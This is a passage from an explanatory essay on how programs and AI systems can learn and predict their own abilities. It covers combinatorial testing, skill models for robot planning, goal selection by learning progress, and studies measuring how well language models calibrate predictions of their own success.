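| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Testing only pairs of settings would have missed 3% of the failures in the medical devices but 38% of those in the network software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of all combinations of four to six settings as "effectively exhaustive", though they aren't guaranteed to find every defect. *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* (Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method can find nearly as many faults as exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests.

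However, these figures cover only the failures that someone noticed. A fault that occurs only when eight particular settings are combined would rarely cause a failure, so the records probably undercount such faults. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that as developers fix the simpler faults, the remaining ones may involve more settings.

A program could use covering arrays to test its own chains by treating each step as a setting with fifty possible values, one for each sub-procedure. Any two steps have 2,500 combinations, so covering all pairs takes at least 2,500 chains. A standard construction based on the prime number 53 needs at most 53 × 53 = 2,809 ten-step chains, out of the 9.8 × 10^16 that exist. In practice, the coverage would be worse, because a chain that breaks down at its third step leaves every pair involving a later step untested. The program also needs a way to tell whether each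 chain produced the right result.

Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists some exceptions. If there are only a few possible inputs, a tester can try them all. A tester can also prove that the program handles every input in a class alike, and then test just one. For example, if the code for opening doors never uses the room number, one test can cover every room with the same kind of door in the same condition.

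### What failed attempts show

By the rule of three, a program that fails all 3,000 of its attempts at a task can also be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1 in 1,000, but only for attempts of the kind it made. The robot could push on the door of room 14 and fail 3,000 times without learning whether pulling would open it. Even a very low success rate may be enough if the program can recognise a success and retrying takes little time or effort. A method that works once in 2,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 6,000. Establishing that a program cannot do something usually takes a proof rather than tests.

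Failures are especially hard to interpret in language models because the result depends heavily on how the evaluator runs the test. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or training it further can each reveal different abilities.

A program's test scores also depend on how much time and effort it is allowed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to twelve models on seven sets of tasks. They gave the models much larger budgets than usual of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and allowed up to 999 submissions per run on most of the task sets. Scores on several sets kept rising well past the usual budgets, and newer models generally scored higher when the budgets were large. The methods were deliberately simple, so McFadyen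 and colleagues treated their results as a lower bound on what such methods can achieve.

*More compute, more capability*, a 2026 summary of this work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), shows that a model that fails a task on a small token budget may succeed on a larger one. About 8% of the tasks in one set of cybersecurity tests were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a simulated cyberattack called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated how long a cybersecurity task could be, measured by the time a person would need, before the best models' success rate fell below 80%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14.

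In the cybersecurity tests, the evaluators told the models whether they had succeeded, so the results show what a model can do when it has a reliable signal of success. A model without that signal might give up too early or submit a wrong answer.

Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that published scores mix what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds that improved weaker models' results without further training. These successes show what the weaker model can do with its scaffold. Whether they are the model's own depends on what we count as part of the program, as in McCarthy and Hayes's examples.

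Further training changes a model, so one that succeeds only after thousands of new examples may have lacked the ability when it failed earlier. If a handful of examples is enough, it is more plausible that the model already had most of what it needed.

On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score stopped rising within the usual budget. A score that stays flat as the budget grows is better evidence of a limit than a single low score, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits and caps on the number of turns can also make scores level off.

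## How can a program learn a model of its own skills?

A program that can't run every chain of its skills can study the skills one at a time. If it learns when each skill works and what that skill changes, it can calculate whether a chain would succeed instead of running it. This learned description is called a skill model.

*Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001) argues that an AI system can keep knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge for itself. Early chess programs followed their programmers' advice about what to play in each kind of position. As the programmers added rules, the rules interacted in unexpected ways, and the programs needed constant repair. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue instead searched through the moves that could follow, so it could confirm for itself that a move led to a good position. But it could not check its formula for scoring positions,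 which people had tuned by hand.

Sutton added that planning programs almost always relied on people to describe what their actions would do. This is practical in chess, where the rules determine the outcome of every move. It is much less practical for a task like taking a bagel to a colleague's office, because the colleague may be out. A skill model can meet Sutton's condition because the program can test the model each time it runs the skill. If the model predicts that pushing door 12 will open it, the delivery robot can push the door and check.

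### Checking a chain without running it

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, worked out what a program must know about its skills to evaluate any chain of them. It needs two things for each skill:

- The start set, I, contains every state from which the skill can run.
- The image, Im(Z, o), contains every state the program might be in after running skill o from some state in the set Z.

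Suppose the program is in a state in a set Z₀ and has to check whether it can run skills o₁, o₂ and o₃ in that order. It first checks that all of Z₀ lies within the start set of o₁. It then computes Z₁ = Im(Z₀, o₁), the states it could be in after the first skill, and checks that all of Z₁ lies within the start set of o₂. It does the same for o₃. To check that the chain reaches a goal, it treats the goal as one more skill, whose start set is the set of goal states.

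Konidaris and colleagues proved that a chain is certain to run if and only if it passes all these checks. Suppose the robot's driving skill stops it 20 to 40 cm from a door. If its opening skill works from 10 to 50 cm, opening can always follow driving. If opening works only from 10 to 30 cm, the sets still overlap, but the chain will succeed only some of the time.

### Fifty skills and 2,500 pairs

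The calculation is simplest when each skill leads to the same set of end states wherever it starts. The program then only has to check, for each ordered pair of skills, whether the second can start from every end state of the first. A program with fifty skills needs fifty skill models and at most 2,500 of these checks, whereas there are about 9.8 × 10^16 possible chains of ten skills. The same checks cover chains of any length, because a chain works if its first skill can start and each later skill can follow the one before it.

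The checks are calculations, so the program has to run its skills only to learn the sets. If a hundred runs of each skill were enough, it would need 5,000 runs in total. The number of possible chains is then an advantage. In the abstract of a 2017 paper listed on the research site CPS-VO, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez wrote that learning skills in a form that lets them be combined gives a "(good!) combinatorial explosion" in a robot's abilities.

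However, most skills change only part of the state. Opening door 12 doesn't affect the battery charge or the lights, so what the robot can do next depends on what it did earlier, and checking pairs of skills is no longer enough. Konidaris and colleagues therefore record which facts each skill changes and carry the others forward. In the worst case, the resulting description can grow exponentially with the number of skills. It lists preconditions and postconditions, so finding a chain of skills that reaches a goal becomes the planning problem that Bylander proved PSPACE-complete. The program can use the model to check chains without running them, but the search may still be long.

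Some skills are also hard to model. The skill "go through the door you are facing" has an end state that depends on the door, so the program has to split it into a separate skill for each door. If every start state led to its own unrelated end state, the skill would have no short description.

### Allowing for uncertainty

A program that learns start sets from experience will get their boundaries slightly wrong. Konidaris and colleagues ran into this problem in a simulated playroom, where one skill moved a hand over an object and another used the object. The first skill stopped in exactly the range of positions that the second required, so a tiny error in either learned range was enough to make the program reject a chain that worked.

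Their solution was to use probabilities. In place of a set of possible states, the program keeps a distribution Z, which gives the chance of being in each state. In place of a start set, it estimates the chance that the skill can start from each state. The chance that it can run step j, given that it has completed the earlier steps, is

eⱼ = Σ Zⱼ₋₁(s) × P(skill j can start from s),

where the sum runs over all states s. The chance of completing the chain is e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ.

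Suppose the robot, after driving to door 12, stops close to the door 80% of the time and further away 20% of the time. It can open the door from every close position and from half of the further ones, so the chance that it can open the door is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. It can enter the room only from a close position. The robot gets to this second step only if it could open the door, and in 0.8/0.9, or 8/9, of those cases it is close. The chance that it can do both steps is therefore 0.9 × 8/9 = 80%. The method gets this right because it updates the distribution after every step. Multiplying 0.9 by the original 0.8 would give 72%, which is too low.

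Konidaris and colleagues tested the method in a computer game in which a character must fetch treasure and return to the start. The character had nine skills, such as climbing a ladder or jumping left, and the program learned its skill models from 4,000 runs of randomly chosen skills. One skill turned a handle that the game's designers had set to move fully 80% of the time, and the program estimated 79.5%. The shortest solution takes 42 skill runs, and there are about 10^40 possible sequences of that length. Using the learned models, a standard planning program found a solution in less than a fifth of a second.

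### When one skill spoils a later one

Konidaris and colleagues also used the method on a real robot with two arms, in a room with a cupboard, a cooler, a water bottle and a light switch. The robot had ten skills, including driving to the cupboard, opening it, turning the switch and picking up the bottle. Some of these skills got in the way of others:

- The light inside the cupboard was so bright that the robot couldn't detect anything in there while it was on.
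- The cupboard door, when open, blocked the light switch.
- The robot needed both hands to open the cupboard or the cooler, so it couldn't open either while holding the bottle.

Suppose the light is on and the robot has to move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard. If it opens the cupboard first, it can no longer reach the switch, so it can't put the bottle inside. The skill of opening the cupboard worked, but its side effect ruled out a later step. Picking up the bottle first doesn't work either, because the robot then has no free hand for the cupboard door.

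The program learned these dependencies from 167 runs of the skills, which the researchers chose by hand to cover a good range of situations. It recorded which skills could start in each situation and what each run changed. It learned twelve rules from camera images, the robot's position and the angles of its joints. One rule was that the robot could pick up the bottle from the cupboard only when the light was off.

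A planning program used these rules and took 5 milliseconds to find a way to move the bottle to the cupboard. The robot opened the cooler but left the bottle in it, drove to the cupboard, switched off the light and opened the cupboard door. It then went back for the bottle.

The rules also contained mistakes. According to one, driving to the cupboard had a 4% chance of turning the light switch, an error caused by compressing the camera images. The program also estimated that opening the cooler failed about 8% of the time, because the lid had bounced shut once in thirteen runs. This is weak evidence, since a skill that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a one in eight chance of failing no more than once in thirteen runs. The researchers had made the task easier by sticking printed markers on the objects for the robot's camera. The rules applied only to this cupboard and this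 cooler, so the robot would have had to learn new ones for another room.

### Choosing what to practise

A program with little time for practice has to choose which goals to practise. It learns little from practising goals it always achieves or goals it can never achieve. Researchers such as Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Adrien Baranes therefore built programs that choose goals by learning progress, which is how much the program's success rate on a goal improves with practice.

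*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) defines learning progress as the success rate after some further practice minus the success rate now. The program can't know its future success rate, so it uses its recent improvement as a guide. Suppose the delivery robot's success rate over the past week has stayed at 98% for ordinary doors and 0% for safes, but has risen from 30% to 50% for sliding doors. It should spend most of its time on sliding doors. Many programs ignore the sign of the change so that they also return to goals they are starting to forget.

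Measuring this progress takes many tests when there are many goals. Testing 25,000 goals once each after every 1,000 practice attempts would take 25 tests for each attempt. A program can avoid these extra tests by updating its estimate for a goal only when it practises that goal, but it then misses improvements that carry over from similar goals. Experts can group similar goals, but this may hide differences within each group, and the program won't detect when practice in one group helps with another.

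MAGELLAN trains an agent to predict its own success rate. The agent in the experiments used a small language model with 248 million adjustable numbers. One copy of the model chose actions, and another used a description of a goal to estimate the chance, C, that the agent would achieve it. After each attempt, training adjusted the second copy to reduce a penalty of −ln C for a success or −ln(1 − C) for a failure. A prediction of 90% therefore gives a penalty of about 0.1 if the agent succeeds and 2.3 if it fails. Because the language model represents similar goals in similar ways, an attempt at one goal also changes the predictions for others like it.

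The program also keeps earlier versions of the predictor. It estimates its learning progress on a goal as the absolute difference between the current prediction and an earlier one, and practises goals in proportion to this estimate. It picks some goals at random so that it doesn't overlook those on which it hasn't yet made progress.

Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a simulated world described in text. Each goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a set of available objects. About 80% of the goals are impossible, often for reasons that take several steps to work out. For example, the agent can't grow a lion without water, because it needs water to get plants. The hardest goals, which involve growing carnivores, make up only 0.1% of the total.

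After 500,000 attempts on a set of 25,000 goals, MAGELLAN was the only method that didn't rely on goals grouped by experts and still reached a success rate of at least 90% on every kind of achievable goal. A method that used the experts' groups learned faster, but the experts had already put all the impossible goals in a separate group.

The researchers also compared predicted and actual success rates on goals that the agent had never practised. The table shows the average gap during training, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the largest possible error:

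| Type of new goal | MAGELLAN | Estimates for practised goals only | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The method in the middle column predicts a success rate of zero for any goal it hasn't practised, so it scored perfectly on carnivores only because its agent never learned to grow them.

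These predictions are knowledge of ability in Minsky's sense, because the agent can answer a question about a goal without attempting it. They are less reliable as evidence of limits. In one run the researchers examined, the predictor grouped a few achievable carnivore goals with the impossible ones, probably because the agent had not fully mastered them. A low prediction may therefore mean that a goal is impossible or that the agent needs more practice. Gaven and colleagues caution against applying their results to real-world settings, since they used a small model in a simple simulated world.

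### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

A program that keeps learning can build on its earlier solutions, but it can also damage them. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a method, OOPS, that protects old solutions by storing them in memory that can't change. New programs can run the stored ones as sub-procedures, or copy them and edit the copies.

Suppose OOPS has a program that solves the first n tasks. To solve the next one as well, it divides its time equally between two searches. One search tries adding new instructions to the end of the existing program. It tests the result only on the new task, because the program finishes all the old tasks without reaching the added instructions. The other search tries entirely new programs and must test them on all n + 1 tasks.

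Schmidhuber tried OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. After a week, OOPS had not solved the puzzle for more than three disks. He then gave it 30 easier tasks before the puzzle, writing n ones followed by n twos for n from 1 to 30. It solved the first five by repeatedly extending one clumsy program. For the sixth, it found a short new program that called itself, which also solved the other 24.

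Within about three more days, OOPS found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi and used it to solve every stack of up to 30 disks, the largest of which takes more than a billion moves. The new program began by making the instructions from the earlier solution more likely to come up in the search, which made the search about 2,000 times more likely to try the right program.

OOPS needs someone to supply a helpful series of tasks, and a badly chosen series can take longer to solve than the final task alone. OOPS also has to undo the effects of every failed attempt, which is easy in a simulation but may be impossible for a physical robot.

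In *POWERPLAY*, Schmidhuber (2011) proposed a program that invents its own tasks. It searches for a new task and a change to itself at the same time, and accepts the pair only if it can show three things:

- The old version of the program can't solve the new task.
- The new version can.
- The new version still solves every earlier task.

Each task comes with a time limit, so the program can check the first point by running the old version until the time is up. The result holds only for that time limit.

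The third point can take the most work. If the program repeats every earlier test each time it adds a task, it will have run about 500,000 tests by its 1,000th task and about 50 million by its 10,000th. Tests of rejected changes add more. Schmidhuber argued that the work of adding a task does not have to keep growing. The program can list the tasks that use each of its parts and, after changing a part, repeat only the tests on that part's list. It can also leave old parts unchanged and only add new ones, as OOPS does in one of its searches, or look for a proof that the old solutions still work.

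These lists have to include everything that affects a solution. Tank and Nama attributed some failures to skills the agent had never invoked, and a list of only the skills that each task invokes would have missed those failures.

PowerPlay's search favours changes that are quick to check, and these tend to affect few earlier tasks. In *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) reported that a neural network trained this way divided itself into modules and often reused parts of earlier solutions.

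Checking old skills is harder in a changing world. Schmidhuber suggested replaying the inputs recorded when the program first solved a task and checking that it still responds with the same actions. This test shows whether the program remembers the skill, but not whether the skill still works. If someone has replaced the lock on door 12, the robot can repeat its old movements exactly and still not get in.

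### Using one model to examine another

Language models can also invent tasks that test what a model can do. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had a "scientist" model write tasks for a "subject" model, which can be the same model. In each round, the scientist receives a sample of earlier tasks, proposes a new type of task and writes code to set and score it. It then compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and keeps it only if it is interestingly new. The subject attempts each remaining task several times, and the system records a capability if the subject succeeds consistently and a weakness if it fails consistently.

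When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, filled both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. The model solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed some much simpler tasks. For example, when told to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat", it did the first two but left "dog" in place.

Sutton's condition applies here too, because the results are only as good as the scoring. Code can score tasks with a single correct answer, but GPT-4o itself judged the more open-ended ones. People who reviewed the results for Lu and colleagues considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' scores, but the errors tended to be passes for answers that the reviewers thought were wrong. Agreement was lowest on the tasks that the reviewers rated very difficult, so the scores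 are least reliable where the model is most likely to be near its limits.

The results also depend on which model invents the tasks. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new ones, many of them more creative or abstract than GPT-4o's own. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest using several models to invent tasks. After GPT-4o had tested itself for 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the tasks it proposed were still new, so the list of its capabilities and weaknesses was far from complete.

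## How well do today's AI systems predict their own success?

A language model can state its chance of completing a task before it starts, so researchers can apply Minsky's criterion to it directly. They ask for a percentage, give the model the task separately, and compare its prediction with the result. MAGELLAN's predictor learned from the results of the agent's attempts, but in most of these experiments the language model has no record of how it did on similar tasks.

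Much of this research goes back to 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues introduced a measure called P(IK), the "probability that I know". Kaddour, Patel and colleagues credit them with showing that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026).

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a system's stated chances of success match its actual success rates. A well-calibrated robot completes about 70% of the jobs that it gives a 70% chance. Discrimination is the ability to give higher chances to jobs the system will complete than to jobs it will fail.

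Suppose the delivery robot has ten jobs and will complete five of them. If it gives every job a 50% chance, its calibration is perfect, but its predictions don't help its owner choose between jobs. If it gives 90% to the five jobs it will complete and 80% to the five it will fail, its average prediction is 35 points too high, but its discrimination is perfect. After seeing some results, its owner could correct for the overconfidence by giving it only the jobs it rates above 85%, but no cutoff would help if it rated every job at 50%.

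Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. To measure calibration error, they group similar predictions, find the gap between the average prediction and the success rate in each group, and average the gaps. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure).

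| Robot's predictions | Overconfidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every job | 0 points | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% for successes, 80% for failures | 35 points | 0.45 | 1 | 0.325 |

Lower Brier scores are better, so the robot that always predicts 50% does better on this measure, even though the other predictions are more useful once the owner has corrected them.

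### Predicting success on short coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They turned off the hidden reasoning that some models do before answering, because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task while working out its prediction.

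Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting their success. In the Claude family, however, more capable models were less overconfident and tended to distinguish the tasks better. Most Claude models still had lower AUROC scores, which measure this ability to distinguish, than several of the Llama and GPT models.

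### Contracts that can lose money

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts to write code. If the model accepted a contract, it earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for an incorrect one. If it declined, its balance stayed the same.

The researchers took 271 tasks that all the original models could solve and 193 that none of them could. They built series of nine contracts covering all 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so each contract had an even chance of being solvable. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would make no profit on average. A model that predicted its success perfectly would make an average of 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 per series.

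The models could see the results of their earlier contracts, and they were told in their instructions that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline more contracts, accepting only about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed at about zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved their profits greatly, mostly by declining more contracts rather than by getting better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. They could already tell them apart to some extent, so they were more likely to decline contracts they would have failed. All the models still predicted success more than half the time on average, although they had failed half of the tasks.

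A model could make bad decisions about contracts because it predicts its success poorly or because it reasons poorly about money. A contract with a probability p of success is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average. If the true chance is 40%, accepting loses 20 cents on average, but a model that estimates 70% would calculate an average gain of 40 cents, so accepting would be rational given its bad estimate.

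To check whether this was what happened, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by its profit so far, w. Within each group, they looked for a threshold such that the model accepted contracts with a higher predicted chance of success and declined the rest. These thresholds correctly accounted for nearly all of the decisions. At the threshold probability p, accepting and declining should be equally attractive to the model, so

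p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where u(w) is the value the model places on having a profit of w dollars. We can choose the scale so that u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. If a model with no profit has a threshold of 60%, for example, then 0.6 + 0.4 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −1.5. Losing a dollar matters one and a half times as much to this model as gaining one.

For every model, the calculated values rose with profit, so the decisions were roughly rational given the inflated predictions. The models were also risk-averse, which is why a small drop in confidence could make them decline many more contracts.

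### Predictions made during longer tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models predict their success better once they have done some of the work. The 499 tasks involved fixing problems in existing software. The models could take up to 70 actions, such as running a command, and after each one they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding.

Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Only four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after their first action. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made them better at this. But their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, which later cancelled out the improvement. Models that used hidden reasoning did no better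 than the others.

Kaddour and colleagues gave 100 harder software tasks to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. It could read the code but couldn't run it. The table shows the average estimates during and after the work:

| Model | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | After the work | Actual success rate |
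|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The models' confidence fell about as much on tasks where they succeeded as on tasks where they failed, so the drop is not good evidence that they were noticing their mistakes. The estimates made after the work were much higher, and came from a copy of the model that saw only the finished changes to the code.

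Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, with AUROC scores of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution leads the model to give less weight to the difficulty of the task. In one case, a model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it lacked the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a neat solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

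### Asking a model to look for faults

Kaddour and colleagues also told the models to look for bugs in the finished work before estimating whether it was correct. One task required a search result to include a new identifier. In an ordinary review, a model gave a failed solution an 85% chance of being correct. When told to look for bugs, it found that a later step would still leave out the identifier and gave the solution a 25% chance.

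Looking for faults reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell almost equally on successful tasks (about 11 points) and failed ones (about 12). Rescaling its original estimates to match its results reduced the error to 0.01. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. For these two models, the search may have provided some information about which solutions were wrong, although the sample was again too small to rule out chance.

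### Small models and models that judge their own work

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models that anyone can download. The models typed commands into a computer to do tasks such as configuring a system or processing data. On the easier of two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2's predictions of its own success before starting were 13 points too high, compared with 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B.

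Much of this difference comes from how often the models succeeded. Their success rates were 73%, 55% and 42%, a wider spread than their average predictions of about 86%, 77% and 80% (each model's success rate plus its overconfidence). On one task from the harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, which by the rule of three puts Qwen's true success rate below about 9%.

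The small models also had more trouble recognising a correct solution, which reduces the benefit of trying again. For each task in the easier set, Suvarna and colleagues collected 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and asked each model to choose the one most likely to be correct. Choosing at random would give a success rate of 42%, and choosing perfectly would give 85%. GLM-5.2 reached 64.6%, while Qwen3.5-9B, choosing among its own attempts, reached 54.2%.

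A model that judges its own work might also favour it. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than another model's, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident whichever solutions they judged, so favouring their own work can't fully explain their overconfidence.

### Does a model know anything special about itself?

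A model can predict better than chance which tasks it will complete without using any information specific to itself. For example, it can predict that it will probably fail a task that looks hard, just as it could for any other model. It would have private access to its abilities if it could also use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Researchers test for this by comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it.

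In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would answer exam-style questions correctly, without showing them its answers. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

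In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 leading models whether they could answer particular questions. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how easy a question had to look before they answered "yes". When one model said it could answer a question and another said it couldn't, the more confident model was hardly more likely to do better, once Moran and Whiting had allowed for the models' overall success rates. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because some models solved the problem while deciding whether they could.

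Private access is hard to detect partly because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would succeed, using either its own internal activity or another model's, recorded while reading the question. On questions where the two models' results differed, using the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions but none for mathematical ones. The factual advantage may arise because a model's activity carries signs of whether it has stored the relevant fact.

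Other experiments test whether models can predict their own behaviour rather than their success. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models received a record of their past behaviour and predicted what they would do in new tests. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did, where 1 would be a perfect match. An outside model given the same record predicted their behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.28. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that one model trained on a second model's behaviour could predict that behaviour as well as the second model could after the same training.

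*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that models' explanations of their own behaviour were more useful for predicting it than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Access to their own written reasoning may explain some of this advantage, but models that don't write out their reasoning also had it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested whether models act on their confidence, instead of asking them to report it. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasing signs of doing so, although the ability was limited and depended on the context.

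### What the newest models know about their weaknesses

In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested 33 models that can process images, including several released in 2026. The models predicted their accuracy on different kinds of tasks, such as counting objects or reading text, and then answered 12,855 questions.

Of the 26 downloadable models in the main analysis, 23 were overconfident. On average, the 26 predicted 84% accuracy and achieved 72%. Two of the strongest commercial models underestimated their accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% overall and achieved 87%, but it predicted its lowest accuracy for finding details in large images, where it achieved 94%.

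The downloadable models' predictions identified the harder of two task types only 52% of the time, with more weight given to pairs that differed widely in difficulty. Other models' average results identified the harder one 94% of the time. The downloadable models' predictions were therefore a poor guide even to what is hard for models in general.

Kim and Moon also looked for knowledge specific to each model. They measured the correlation between how much better or worse a model did than other models and how much higher or lower its predictions were than theirs. The average correlation was only 0.12, and the uncertainty range included zero. But when they let each model answer five questions of each type and measured the probability it assigned to its own answers, the average correlation rose to 0.26. For GPT-6 Luna, it rose from −0.03 to 0.46.

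Once a model starts answering, useful information about its weaknesses can appear, even if nobody tells it which answers are correct. Models don't seem to express this information well in words. When Kim and Moon asked models immediately after each answer how likely it was to be right, their estimates had a correlation of only 0.13 with whether the answers were right.

### Training models to predict better

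A program can improve its predictions by learning from its results. Kim and Moon showed models 15 of their past answers to questions of the same type, marked right or wrong. The average error in their predicted accuracy fell from 22 points to 12. When the models saw the same answers unmarked, the error fell only to 19.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to estimate its chance of success at every step of a task. Part of its reward was

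1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated chance and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. This rewards honest predictions. If the true chance is 30%, a prediction of 30% earns an average of 0.79, while a prediction of 90% earns only 0.43.

In simulated household tasks, this kind of training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent less successful. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it was likely to fail. It was worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. A delivery robot with this weakness might know that room 14 is usually a problem but not notice that its current attempt is going wrong.

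A model can also appear to foresee its success partly because its predictions track the length of the attempt. On recorded attempts in two of three simulated settings, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output separated successes from failures better than the trained model's predictions did. After Hathidara controlled for these two factors, the trained model still had AUROC scores between 0.63 and 0.81 across the three settings, while the untrained model's scores were close to 0.5, which is chance level.

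Kim and Moon trained three models to predict their own accuracy on some types of task, then tested whether this ability carried over to other types. Before training, the predictions were 13 to 16 points too high on average, and afterwards they were within about 2 points of the true figure. The models had learned how accurate they were overall, but they still identified which of two new types they would do better on in only 48% to 68% of cases.

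Even this limited knowledge can help a model decide which tasks to pass to a stronger system. On a scale where 0 means choosing at random and 1 means choosing perfectly, training on their own results raised three models' average score from 0.10 to 0.59. Training on another model's results raised it to 0.49, so most of the improvement didn't depend on a model learning about itself. Choosing by the average results of other models worked better than either. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that a predictor trained on the records of eight models was about 2 percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on each model's record alone.

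## How can a proof cover cases that no test has run?

A program that predicts its success from past results can only estimate it, and the estimate may be wrong for cases unlike the past ones. A proof can guarantee a result for every case of a certain kind, even if there are infinitely many. Dijkstra argued that confidence in a program, as in the multiplier, must come from its structure, meaning its instructions and the order in which they run. Two programs may give the same output for every input, but only one may be simple enough to prove correct.

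Dijkstra named three aids for reasoning about a program's structure:

- **Enumeration** is going through the instructions one by one, and through each case where the program can do more than one thing.
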